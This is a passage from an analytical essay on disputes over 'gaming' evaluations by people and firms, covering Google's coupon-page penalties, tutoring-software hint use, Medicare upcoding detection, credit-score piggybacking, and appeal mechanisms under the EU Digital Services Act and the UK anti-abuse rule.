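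Google called the inquiry misguided. It said its policy protects searchers from scams and honest sites from being displaced, that many smaller creators support it, and that a German court had found it valid, reasonable and consistently applied. The Commission, however, was concerned with how the policy affected a normal source of income for newspapers. That effect can be a serious problem even if Google is right about why the coupons rank highly.

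Google's critics also say that it had something to gain. Kirkwood quotes Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, as claiming that Google launched its own coupon services directly after penalising all its rivals. If so, the timing is suspicious, but a company could sincerely object to misleading coupon pages and also hope to profit from their absence. Stronger evidence that Google's commercial interests affect its rankings comes from a separate case, in which the European Commission found that Google Search ranks its parent company's own services, including comparison shopping and flight booking, more favourably than others (*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). This finding makes it harder to treat Google as a neutral judge of who deserves a high ranking, though it doesn't show that any particular coupon page deserved one.

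In the spring of 2026, Google offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites*, May 2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that, from 30 August, penalties its reviewers impose under the policy would have no effect on searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the coupon section as a separate site in those searches, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so a page that ranks in Berlin may not appear in results in Boston (Rijo, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, 2026).

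The change was meant to settle the inquiry, which could have led to a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide turnover, according to a Reuters report cited in Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026). InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the change and said it would keep monitoring Google. The August arrangement appears to still be in force in early December 2026.

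Google still calls coupon pages of this kind an attempt to manipulate its results, wherever the searcher lives, but the consequences it faced for penalising them in Europe changed. Google can evidently change how it penalises a practice while still calling it manipulation, and here its interests affected only the penalty.

The European arrangement also raises the question of why Google needed a penalty. Suppose a coupon page would rank 15th on its own but ranks third because it benefits from the reputation of the newspaper hosting it. Treating it as a separate site would move it to 15th, while a demotion to 60th would rank it too low. Google already had the milder method in 2024, when it explained that it sometimes measures parts of a site independently and that this is not a demotion. It could reply that its software doesn't always recognise such sections, or that a publisher that risks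 no penalty will keep trying. Those are reasonable arguments for deterrence, but deterrence goes beyond the aim of ranking pages accurately.

### What rules and news reports can show

Petre, Duffy and Hund (2019) used company guidelines and 105 news articles to study three disputes in which Google, Facebook and Instagram accused users of gaming their algorithms, then reduced the users' visibility, suspended them or banned them. According to Rutgers University's summary of the findings, *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, the companies drew vague and inconsistent lines between legitimate and illegitimate ways of getting noticed, and those lines largely reflected the companies' material interests.

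Petre and her co-authors call the underlying attitude "platform paternalism". The companies' guidelines and the press present the companies as neutral umpires and the users they punish as cheats. In AdExchanger's *Why Google, Facebook and Instagram Are Being Hypocritical*, Petre said that this picture obscures the fact that platforms mainly act to protect their own financial interests. She accepts that somebody has to draw a line and that any line will be somewhat arbitrary.

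Reporters sometimes adopt an operator's word. On the day the Commission opened its inquiry, RTÉ reported that Google had begun cracking down on "companies gaming its search algorithm". The dispute was about whether publishers with coupon pages were doing anything wrong, though the report also gave the Commission's side.

Guidelines and articles are good evidence that the lines are vague, since anyone can read two rules and see that they conflict. They are weaker evidence about motive. A company that cared only about profit would ban fake likes because advertisers don't want to pay for them, but so would a company that cared only about its users, who don't want to be misled. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need to find conduct that misleads users but makes the company money, and check whether the company bans it as readily as fake likes. Internal emails might also help.

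Texts also can't show how accurate the accusations were. Suppose Instagram suspends 1,000 accounts for buying followers. To find out how many of them did, someone would have to examine a sample of the accounts rather than 105 articles about other disputes. Articles also tend to cover large or surprising cases, so if 990 of the suspensions were right and ten were wrong, the press might well report only the ten.

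### Pupils who click through the hints

Educational researchers have checked the label "gaming" against a separate measure of the target, which neither Google nor its critics have done in public. Tutoring software gives pupils problems to solve, with feedback on each answer and a series of hints, the last of which usually gives the answer. A pupil can therefore finish a lesson by clicking through the hints until the answer appears, or by trying answers until the program accepts one.

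Baker and colleagues (2004) studied 70 pupils who were learning about scatterplots with such a program. Classroom observers noted how often pupils gamed it by exploiting its feedback and hints to get right answers and move on. Pupils who often gamed it scored substantially lower on a later test than those who never did, even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. Other off-task behaviour, such as chatting, was associated with much smaller losses in learning.

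The label tracked the target fairly well on average, but this doesn't show that gaming caused the poor results. A pupil may click through the hints because she is lost, and she might have learned as little by staring at the problem. In the same year, Baker and colleagues reported a method for detecting gaming from the program's records. They found that the pupils who gamed fell into two groups, one that learned poorly and one that did well anyway, and they designed the detector to find the first group. Among pupils who click through the hints, a teacher has much more reason to worry about one who can't draw a scatterplot than about one who already can and wants to finish.

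Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) went further and argued that some of the flagged behaviour was a way of learning. Mathematics teachers often ask pupils to think through a worked example, which is a problem with its solution. A pupil who skips the vague early hints to reach the answer in the last one may be making a worked example for herself. The researchers used how long pupils spent on their steps to distinguish good use of the last hint from bad, and found that their model predicted how much pupils learned.

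Suppose two pupils each click through four hints in five seconds. One copies the answer at once, and the other spends half a minute working out why it is right before moving on. A detector that counts only clicks would flag both. A detector that also measures the pause could avoid flagging the second pupil, but the pause is only a proxy for thinking. A pupil who looks out of the window for half a minute produces the same record.

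The researchers could make this correction partly because they had a way to test for the target and partly because little depended on the label. The pupils and the school both stood to gain from better learning, and nobody made money when a pupil was flagged. Some pupils presumably just wanted to finish the lesson, so they might have disagreed with the researchers about the target, but the researchers could still find out whether a particular way of using hints was associated with learning.

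### Who has the most diagnoses?

In health insurance, the target is much harder to check and far more money is at stake. Medicare, the American public health insurance system for people aged 65 and over, pays private insurers to cover some of its members and bases the payments on the diagnoses the insurers report. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) studies how to find the insurers most inclined to report diagnoses that members don't have, an illegal practice known as *upcoding*. The paper cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government can't audit every insurer closely, so it would help to know which ones to audit first.

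The obvious method is to audit the insurers that report the most illness, but Chang and colleagues show why this can fail. In their model, an insurer whose members truly have a condition at rate *d\** chooses a reported rate *d* that maximises

*R*(*d*) − *λc*(*d* − *d\**)

Here *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating, and *λ* measures how strongly that cost deters this insurer, so an insurer with a low *λ* is more willing to game. In the example, the payment is *d* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer does best by adding 1/(2*λ*) to the true rate.

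Suppose one insurer has fairly healthy members, with a true rate of 5% and a *λ* of 10. It adds five percentage points and reports 10%. A second insurer has sicker members, with a true rate of 12% and a *λ* of 30. It adds about 1.7 points and reports nearly 14%. An auditor who went by the reported rates would start with the second insurer, although the first exaggerates three times as much.

Chang and colleagues prove that nobody can work out *λ* from the reported rate alone, because the true rate is unknown. They also prove that one can rank insurers by *λ* if one can estimate what each would have reported about the same patients, which their method does with a statistical model. They tested it on simulated data with 20 insurers whose true ranking they knew. When the insurers' patients differed a lot, auditing the seven it ranked worst caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, against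 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records. The new method had no advantage when the patients were alike.

Chang and colleagues assume that insurers never report too little and that any difference between the reported rate and the true rate is due to gaming. Their ranking of insurers depends on these assumptions, but the simulation can't test them because they are built into its data. Suppose two insurers have comparable members, and A reports diabetes in 14% of them while B reports it in 11%. The method will rank A as more willing to game, but whether gaming explains the difference depends on the true rate, which the method doesn't observe.

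| True rate of diabetes | Insurer A reports 14% | Insurer B reports 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Adds three points | Is accurate |
| 12.5% | Adds 1.5 points | Misses 1.5 points |
| 14% | Is accurate | Misses three points |

Insurers accused of upcoding can argue that the last row describes them, and that they have more diagnoses because they keep more complete records and look harder for illnesses that others miss. This could be true of some insurers and an excuse for others. The difference matters a great deal to patients, who may benefit when an insurer finds an untreated illness but not when it invents one. A blood test can often show whether a patient has diabetes, but the ranking was meant to reduce the expensive work of checking patients one at a time.

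The government can overpay insurers even when their records are complete and honest. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 members have diabetes, which adds $2,400 a year to the cost of each one's care, but ordinary records list only 80 of them. If the government bases its prices on those records, the basic rate it pays for every member includes the extra cost of the other 20. An insurer that truthfully records all 100 is then paid twice for that extra cost, and receives about $48,000 a year more than its members' care costs.

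Whether this insurer has gamed the formula depends, as it did for the diabetic woman, on whether the target is illness or cost. Its records now describe the members' illnesses more accurately, but they also raise the members' predicted costs while the actual costs stay the same. The government may reasonably want its money back in either case, but it could recover the money by changing the prices for everyone, without accusing a truthful insurer of gaming.

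Chang and colleagues also applied their method to real data. Private insurers' claims aren't widely available, so the researchers used records of 37,893 people in ordinary Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, and treated each American state as a single agent. Using people's characteristics and diagnoses from 2018, they ranked the states by how readily doctors there diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They then compared this ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state.

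States that ranked high for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, which other researchers suspect of upcoding, but the correlations were weak. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of for-profit providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy. It was the only one of the top five to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, and about five of the 104 comparisons would reach that threshold by chance alone. A state would also appear to have more upcoding if its clinics tested more of their older patients for diabetes.

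Chang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the Medicare study exploratory and say the method ignores differences in the quality of care. They also warn that people could use it to make "weaponized accusations of gaming" against those less able to respond, and they recommend running it alongside existing audits for a while before acting on the results. With those precautions, the ranking could help the government decide whom to audit, but it would be poor grounds for a fine.

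### Cheating or shrewdness

Bambauer and Zarsky conjecture that people call the same conduct cheating in low-status people and shrewdness in high-status people. If true, this would matter in all these settings, but none of the studies above tests it directly. Researchers could do so fairly easily by giving participants the same description of an adaptation, changing only who did it, and asking whether "cheating" or "shrewdness" fits better. Half might read about a barrister's son who learned test-taking tricks, and the other half about a cleaner's son who learned the same ones.

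An experiment would also need to keep the stakes equal. If a cleaner hides a missed payment to get a small loan and an executive hides one to get a large loan, the cases differ in loan size as well as status. And participants might judge the executive more harshly because he had less need to do it.

The cases in this section don't fit the conjecture neatly. JC Penney was a large retailer and some of the publishers with coupon pages are established newspapers, yet operators still accused them. The American doctors who exaggerated to insurers had high status, and at least one headline said they "deceive", though the public seemed fairly relaxed about the exaggeration. Perhaps status protects people less from being called deceptive than from being blamed for it.

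Status may also affect what people can do once an operator has penalised them. Becker's examples of boys whom the police treated differently for similar offences suggest this, as does the dispute over coupons. European publishers complained through their associations and an antitrust lawyer, and Google stopped applying the penalties in Europe within ten months of the inquiry's opening. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers' spam revenue while small sites burned* contrasts this with how Google treated independent website owners who had lost their traffic after an algorithm change. Google invited some of them to a meeting, where it acknowledged that the change had unintentionally destroyed good sites but offered no compensation or faster recovery.

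The comparison is imperfect, because Google hadn't accused the independent owners of anything and the Digital Markets Act gave the Commission a reason to take up the publishers' case. *PPC Land* also plainly sides with the small sites and regards the publishers' coupon income as spam revenue. But a small site that ranks below a newspaper's third-party coupons has a complaint too, against the newspaper. Even if Google's penalty was too harsh on the publisher, it may have been the small site's only protection while Google's software did not yet distinguish the coupons from the news.

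## Who should have the final say when the label is disputed

The newspaper with the coupons and the small site that ranks below it both want someone to hear their complaints about Google, and they want opposite results. People who disagree about what a ranking or a grade is for may never agree on whose aims should count, but they might still agree on a fair way to decide what happens to a particular web page or student. On this procedural view, a label such as "gaming" should have consequences only if it comes from a process that both sides had reason to accept beforehand.

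At a minimum, people should know the rule in advance, be told the reasons for a decision against them, have a chance to respond, and be able to ask someone with no stake in the outcome to review the decision. The insurer and the man with the dog can disagree about whether his trick was a lie and still agree that he should see the evidence before he loses his points.

### Three jobs

Operators often make the rule, apply it to each case, and hear complaints from people who think the operator got a case wrong. The best arguments for giving operators the final say mostly concern making the rule. A lender bears the loss when a borrower defaults, which is a good reason to let it choose its cutoff, but that doesn't justify letting it decide whether its own employee misread a payslip.

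The case for letting operators apply their own rules is mostly practical, since no court could review every post a social network removes. Operators have a weaker claim to settle disputes, because they would be judging their own work, often with their own money at stake. How much this matters depends on the stakes and on how easily people can leave, so a chess club has a better claim than a mortgage lender to write its rules, apply them and settle disputes about them.

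Existing arrangements divide the jobs differently:

| | Makes the rule | Applies it first | Reviews a disputed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU social networks | The platform | The platform | The platform, an outside body or a court |
| UK tax avoidance | Parliament | The tax authority | An advisory panel, then a tribunal |
| US credit scores | The scoring company and lenders, within equal-credit law | The lender | Regulators and courts |

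### What European platforms owe their users

Suppose Instagram suspends a shop's account for buying followers. Under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), Instagram must tell the shop why and explain how to object. The shop can complain to Instagram, go to court, or take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, users needn't complain to the platform first, and those who lose don't have to pay the platform's costs. The body's decision isn't binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

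The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. This shows that platforms will correct many decisions when users ask. The 30% isn't an error rate for all decisions, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

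The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger ones, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It could examine the content in 2,907 of these cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, most of them about suspended accounts, the platform didn't send the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Black Belt News Network reports that YouTube "strongly" disputed the Centre's earlier findings because the Centre hadn't reviewed all the content, though the Centre's complaint was that YouTube hadn't helped.

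Winning a dispute may also change nothing for the user. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five of the nine certified bodies. At one of them, User Rights, disputes with TikTok ended in line with the body's view almost 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for disputes with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% against Meta. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms taking its decisions seriously, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by the choice of measure.

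The Act also largely leaves platforms to set the rules by which disputes are judged. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law. Appeals Centre Europe reviews whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights. If Instagram bans pods, whose members like each other's photographs, a user accused of joining one can deny it, but she will struggle to argue that pods are fair.

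People on both sides of a dispute can use the system. In 39% of the Centre's eligible cases, users wanted the platform to remove something it had left up, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those it could review. A shop that loses customers to a rival with fake reviews may therefore be able to bring a dispute. A small site that ranks below a newspaper's coupons in search results probably can't, because this part of the Act applies to online platforms, which don't clearly include search engines. The publishers who complained about Google relied on a separate EU inquiry.

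### "Cannot reasonably be regarded as reasonable"

Britain's 2013 general anti-abuse rule covers people who keep to the letter of a tax provision while defeating its purpose, which is close to what Hill calls gaming. According to Tax Adviser, the rule applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

An official at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, can call a scheme abusive only if she shows both that it is unreasonable and that nobody could reasonably think otherwise. If informed people disagree about a scheme, and both views are defensible, the taxpayer wins. Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test.

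Before HMRC can use the rule, it usually has to refer the case to an independent advisory panel, three of whose members give an opinion. HMRC then decides, and the taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal, which will know the panel's opinion. The taxpayer gets an outside opinion before HMRC acts, whereas the shop on Instagram gets one only after losing its account.

Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* describes the first case in which the panel sided with a taxpayer, in April 2022. A company with only a few owners owes a tax charge if it lends one of them money and the loan is still outstanding nine months after the company's year ends. Without this charge, owners could take their profits as loans and avoid the tax on dividends. In the 2022 case, the company had lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million. Shortly before the charge fell due,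 he repaid the loans with money borrowed from the company's subsidiary.

The panel found that the arrangements "clearly set out to defeat the policy objectives" of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it. It still called them a reasonable course of action, because the steps weren't contrived, the subsidiary charged a commercial rate of interest, and the new loan could lead to a tax charge of its own. Above all, the panel thought the law's failure to cover loans within a group was too "big and obvious" a gap for the anti-abuse rule to fill.

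If the operator's purpose decides, this was plainly gaming. The panel accepted that the shareholder had defeated that purpose, and left the remedy to the rule-makers. Tax Journal's *Close companies take care* reports that the October 2024 Budget later withdrew the relief that similar chains of loans relied on, for arrangements made from 30 October that year. Whether or not the panel's opinion prompted it, the change applied only to arrangements people made after they could have known about it.

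Google could use this double reasonableness test in its dispute with publishers. A reasonable person could think it acceptable for a newspaper to publish another company's coupons, since newspapers have long printed them. Google would therefore have trouble justifying a penalty, but it could still change its rule and rank the coupons separately from the news.

### Spouses and piggybackers

Rule-making can need an outside check too, because a defence against gaming may harm people who weren't gaming. In the United States, a credit card holder can add someone else to the account as an "authorised user", who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account usually appears in that person's credit history. Parents add their children, and spouses add each other. Some companies also began paying people with good credit records to add strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. This raises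 the stranger's credit score without making them more likely to repay.

FICO reportedly announced in 2007 that its next scoring formula would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped piggybacking, but it would also have removed the credit history of people, often wives, who had always used a card in their spouse's name. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who consider credit history to count accounts that both spouses may use. In 2008, after consulting regulators, FICO said it would keep counting authorised-user accounts and look for ways to reduce the effect of those that had been bought.

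If 95 of every 100 authorised users are relatives and five are paying strangers, ignoring all 100 would correct five scores and make up to 95 others less informative. A company that sells scores might accept that trade if the accuracy of those 95 scores were worth little to its customers. The law took away part of that choice by protecting spouses, who didn't have to appeal individually. But the rule doesn't help a grandson. And if the company keeps its method of spotting strangers secret, a wife whom it mistakes for one will find it hard to object.

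### Making operators prove that gaming is the problem

An outside reviewer needs evidence that the operator usually holds. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg propose obtaining it in stages. Operators whose decisions matter to the public would first have to publish how outcomes differ between social groups and how often the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people in each group. Applicants can't learn what to change from these figures, so operators can't object that publishing them would help people game the system.

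An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A system that is wrong about 10% of people overall might be wrong about 3% of a large group and 35% of a small one. Strong disparities between groups, or many more mistakes of one kind than the other, would create a *rebuttable presumption* in favour of more disclosure. The operator would then have to give a good reason for the pattern or reveal more. If an operator said it had no idea of its system's error rates, Cofone and Strandburg think policymakers might well ban the system.

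Cofone and Strandburg demand that operators justify their warnings about gaming, which is hardest to do when the proxy is very good. A charity that hires people who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years can make that criterion public, since few people would do that just to get the job. They allow an exception when the link between proxy and target is accidental. For example, visits to a gang's hideout may be an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

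Cofone and Strandburg also argue that gaming hardly matters when the proxy is poor, because anyone who gets round it may be correcting an error. This seems hasty, because most of the people a poor proxy rejects may still be unqualified. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a screen misjudges 40% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified. It rejects 20 qualified people and 570 unqualified ones, so nearly all of those who then learned a trick for passing would be gaming it. But the screen is nearly useless anyway, since only 7% of those it accepts are qualified, against 5% of all applicants. Even if everybody learned the trick, the operator would lose very little, so the conclusion that the operator should disclose a poor proxy still holds.

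That leaves proxies of middling quality, for which gaming can be a real risk. For these, Cofone and Strandburg would have operators show the sensitive details only to an auditor, an expert agency or a court.

European law already has something similar for individual cases. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a bare formula isn't. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. As van den Boom points out, that weighing has to happen case by case,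 so people still lack a single clear right they can count on.

A ruling of this kind helps the customer understand the decision but doesn't settle what she may do next. If she learns that a shorter list of past addresses would have got her the contract, she could remove an address that was never hers or omit a real one.

### Does openness help cheats?

Explanations can help people who adapt in bad faith. If Instagram tells the shop that it suspended the account for gaining 4,000 followers in an hour, companies that sell followers will learn to deliver them more slowly. But an innocent shop needs the same detail to reply that it had just appeared on television. Instagram can't give the explanation only to innocent shops, since it doesn't yet know which shops are innocent.

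Some evidence suggests that openness harms operators less than they fear. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2022), which found that making an algorithm transparent may improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort. The firm in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* also discourages manipulation with a threshold it has announced, but the model compares only firms with public rules, so it can't show that a public rule works better than a secret one.

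Secrecy is easier to justify where knowing the rule would mainly help people lie. An insurer that investigates only claims above a certain amount could disclose the threshold to an auditor but not to drivers. The British tax panel gives warning without publishing an exact limit by publishing anonymised opinions on past schemes. Google could likewise publish reasoned decisions on particular link-buying cases without saying how many bought links it will overlook.

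### Delay and money

Appeals take time, and people with money can wait longer. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision. That may be tolerable for someone who has lost a photograph, but not for a shop that gets most of its orders through a suspended account. The tax panel can be far slower. Its *Opinion Notice issued on 29 October 2024* (2024) concerns transactions that began in March 2017. HMRC (2021) says that the time limit for claiming the tax could run out before the process ended, and that between 2016 and 2020 officials could make provisional adjustments to prevent this. Delay can help a rich taxpayer against the state as well as a platform against a shop.

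The European system answers part of this objection by having platforms pay for the outside bodies, which are free or nearly free to users. It also allows early settlement, and Eder and colleagues report that in 36% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform changed its decision before the body had to rule. None of these figures show users' income or education, so we can't tell whether the system mostly helps people who would have managed anyway. A courier who has lost a week of good shifts because of a score may not know that any such right exists, or whether it covers him.

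Group disclosure helps most with this problem, since one finding that a system wrongly rejects far more women than men could help thousands of applicants who would never have appealed. It helps less when someone's case is unusual. An operator can also shorten the wait by taking steps it can easily undo. For example, Instagram could stop counting the suspicious followers while it investigates, and let the shop keep selling.

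### The panel has a standpoint too

Outside reviewers have their own views and interests. When the British government set up its panel, Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that its members would apply an "incredibly select view of what is reasonable". It predicted that HMRC would rarely go ahead if even one member sided with the taxpayer, in effect giving each member a veto.

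Tax Journal's *Reasonable to avoid s 455 but is it an unreasonable charge* reports that the panel had issued nearly two dozen opinions before one went the taxpayer's way, so its record doesn't bear out the fear that it would protect tax avoiders. But this doesn't show that the panel is impartial, because HMRC chooses which cases to send and may send only the ones it expects to win. HMRC's commissioners also appoint the members, as the GAAR Advisory Panel's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* explains. The official guidance also limits what can count as a reasonable view. Tax Research UK's *The argument that tax avoidance is legal is now dead and gone* (2013) quotes a passage saying that some views are unreasonable under the rule even though they may be common.

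The European bodies have a different weakness. Users choose which body hears their dispute and platforms pay for it, so a body that often sides with users may attract more cases and fees. CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from a trade association for technology companies, criticizes the Act for requiring "necessary" expertise without defining it. The criticism is fair, though the association's members would benefit from having fewer bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, at least, doesn't automatically side with users. It agreed with the platform in 65% of the account suspensions it could review.

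Cofone and Strandburg concede that every intermediary creates a new chance for someone to serve their own interests. They suggest paying attention to who funds auditors and perhaps giving group representatives a legal duty of loyalty. A panel could also include people from both sides of the evaluation, so that couriers as well as managers judge a disputed shift score. The double reasonableness test also helps because panel members must consider whether someone could reasonably disagree with them, so tax lawyers who dislike a scheme can still conclude that others could reasonably accept it.

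These measures reduce a panel's bias but don't remove it. An operator that hears its own appeals is also biased, however, and usually has more to gain from the result, so a panel is worth having if it is less biased than the operator.

### When a fair process reaches the wrong answer

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguished two kinds of fair procedure. If people make a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money results is fair, because nothing else determines who ought to have won. In a criminal trial, by contrast, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

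Deciding whether someone gamed an evaluation is more like a trial, where a fair procedure can still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a rival bought the 4,000 followers to get the shop suspended. Instagram gives its reasons, the shop replies, and an independent reviewer studies the records, which look just as they would if the shop had bought the followers itself. Instagram and the reviewer both act properly, but the reviewer upholds the suspension of a shop that never gamed anything.

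Mistakes can also favor users. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with platforms about most of the suspensions it could review, so many of the users who won by default had probably broken the rules. Ruling for the user may be the right response to a platform that won't produce its evidence, but it doesn't show that the user followed the rules.

A fair hearing also can't fix a bad target. The law firm that hires by golf score could publish its scoring system, show each candidate her scorecard and let her appeal to an independent golfer. A capable student who never learned to play would still lose at every stage, and each decision would be correct under the firm's rule. Only a challenge to the rule itself would help her, and most appeal bodies have no power to hear one.

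Someone who loses after a fair hearing may have good reason to accept the consequences for now, much as a player accepts an umpire's call. She doesn't have to believe the decision was right, and she can keep saying it was wrong. If the shop later finds the rival's receipt for the followers, Instagram should reopen the case, even if the first hearing was fair.
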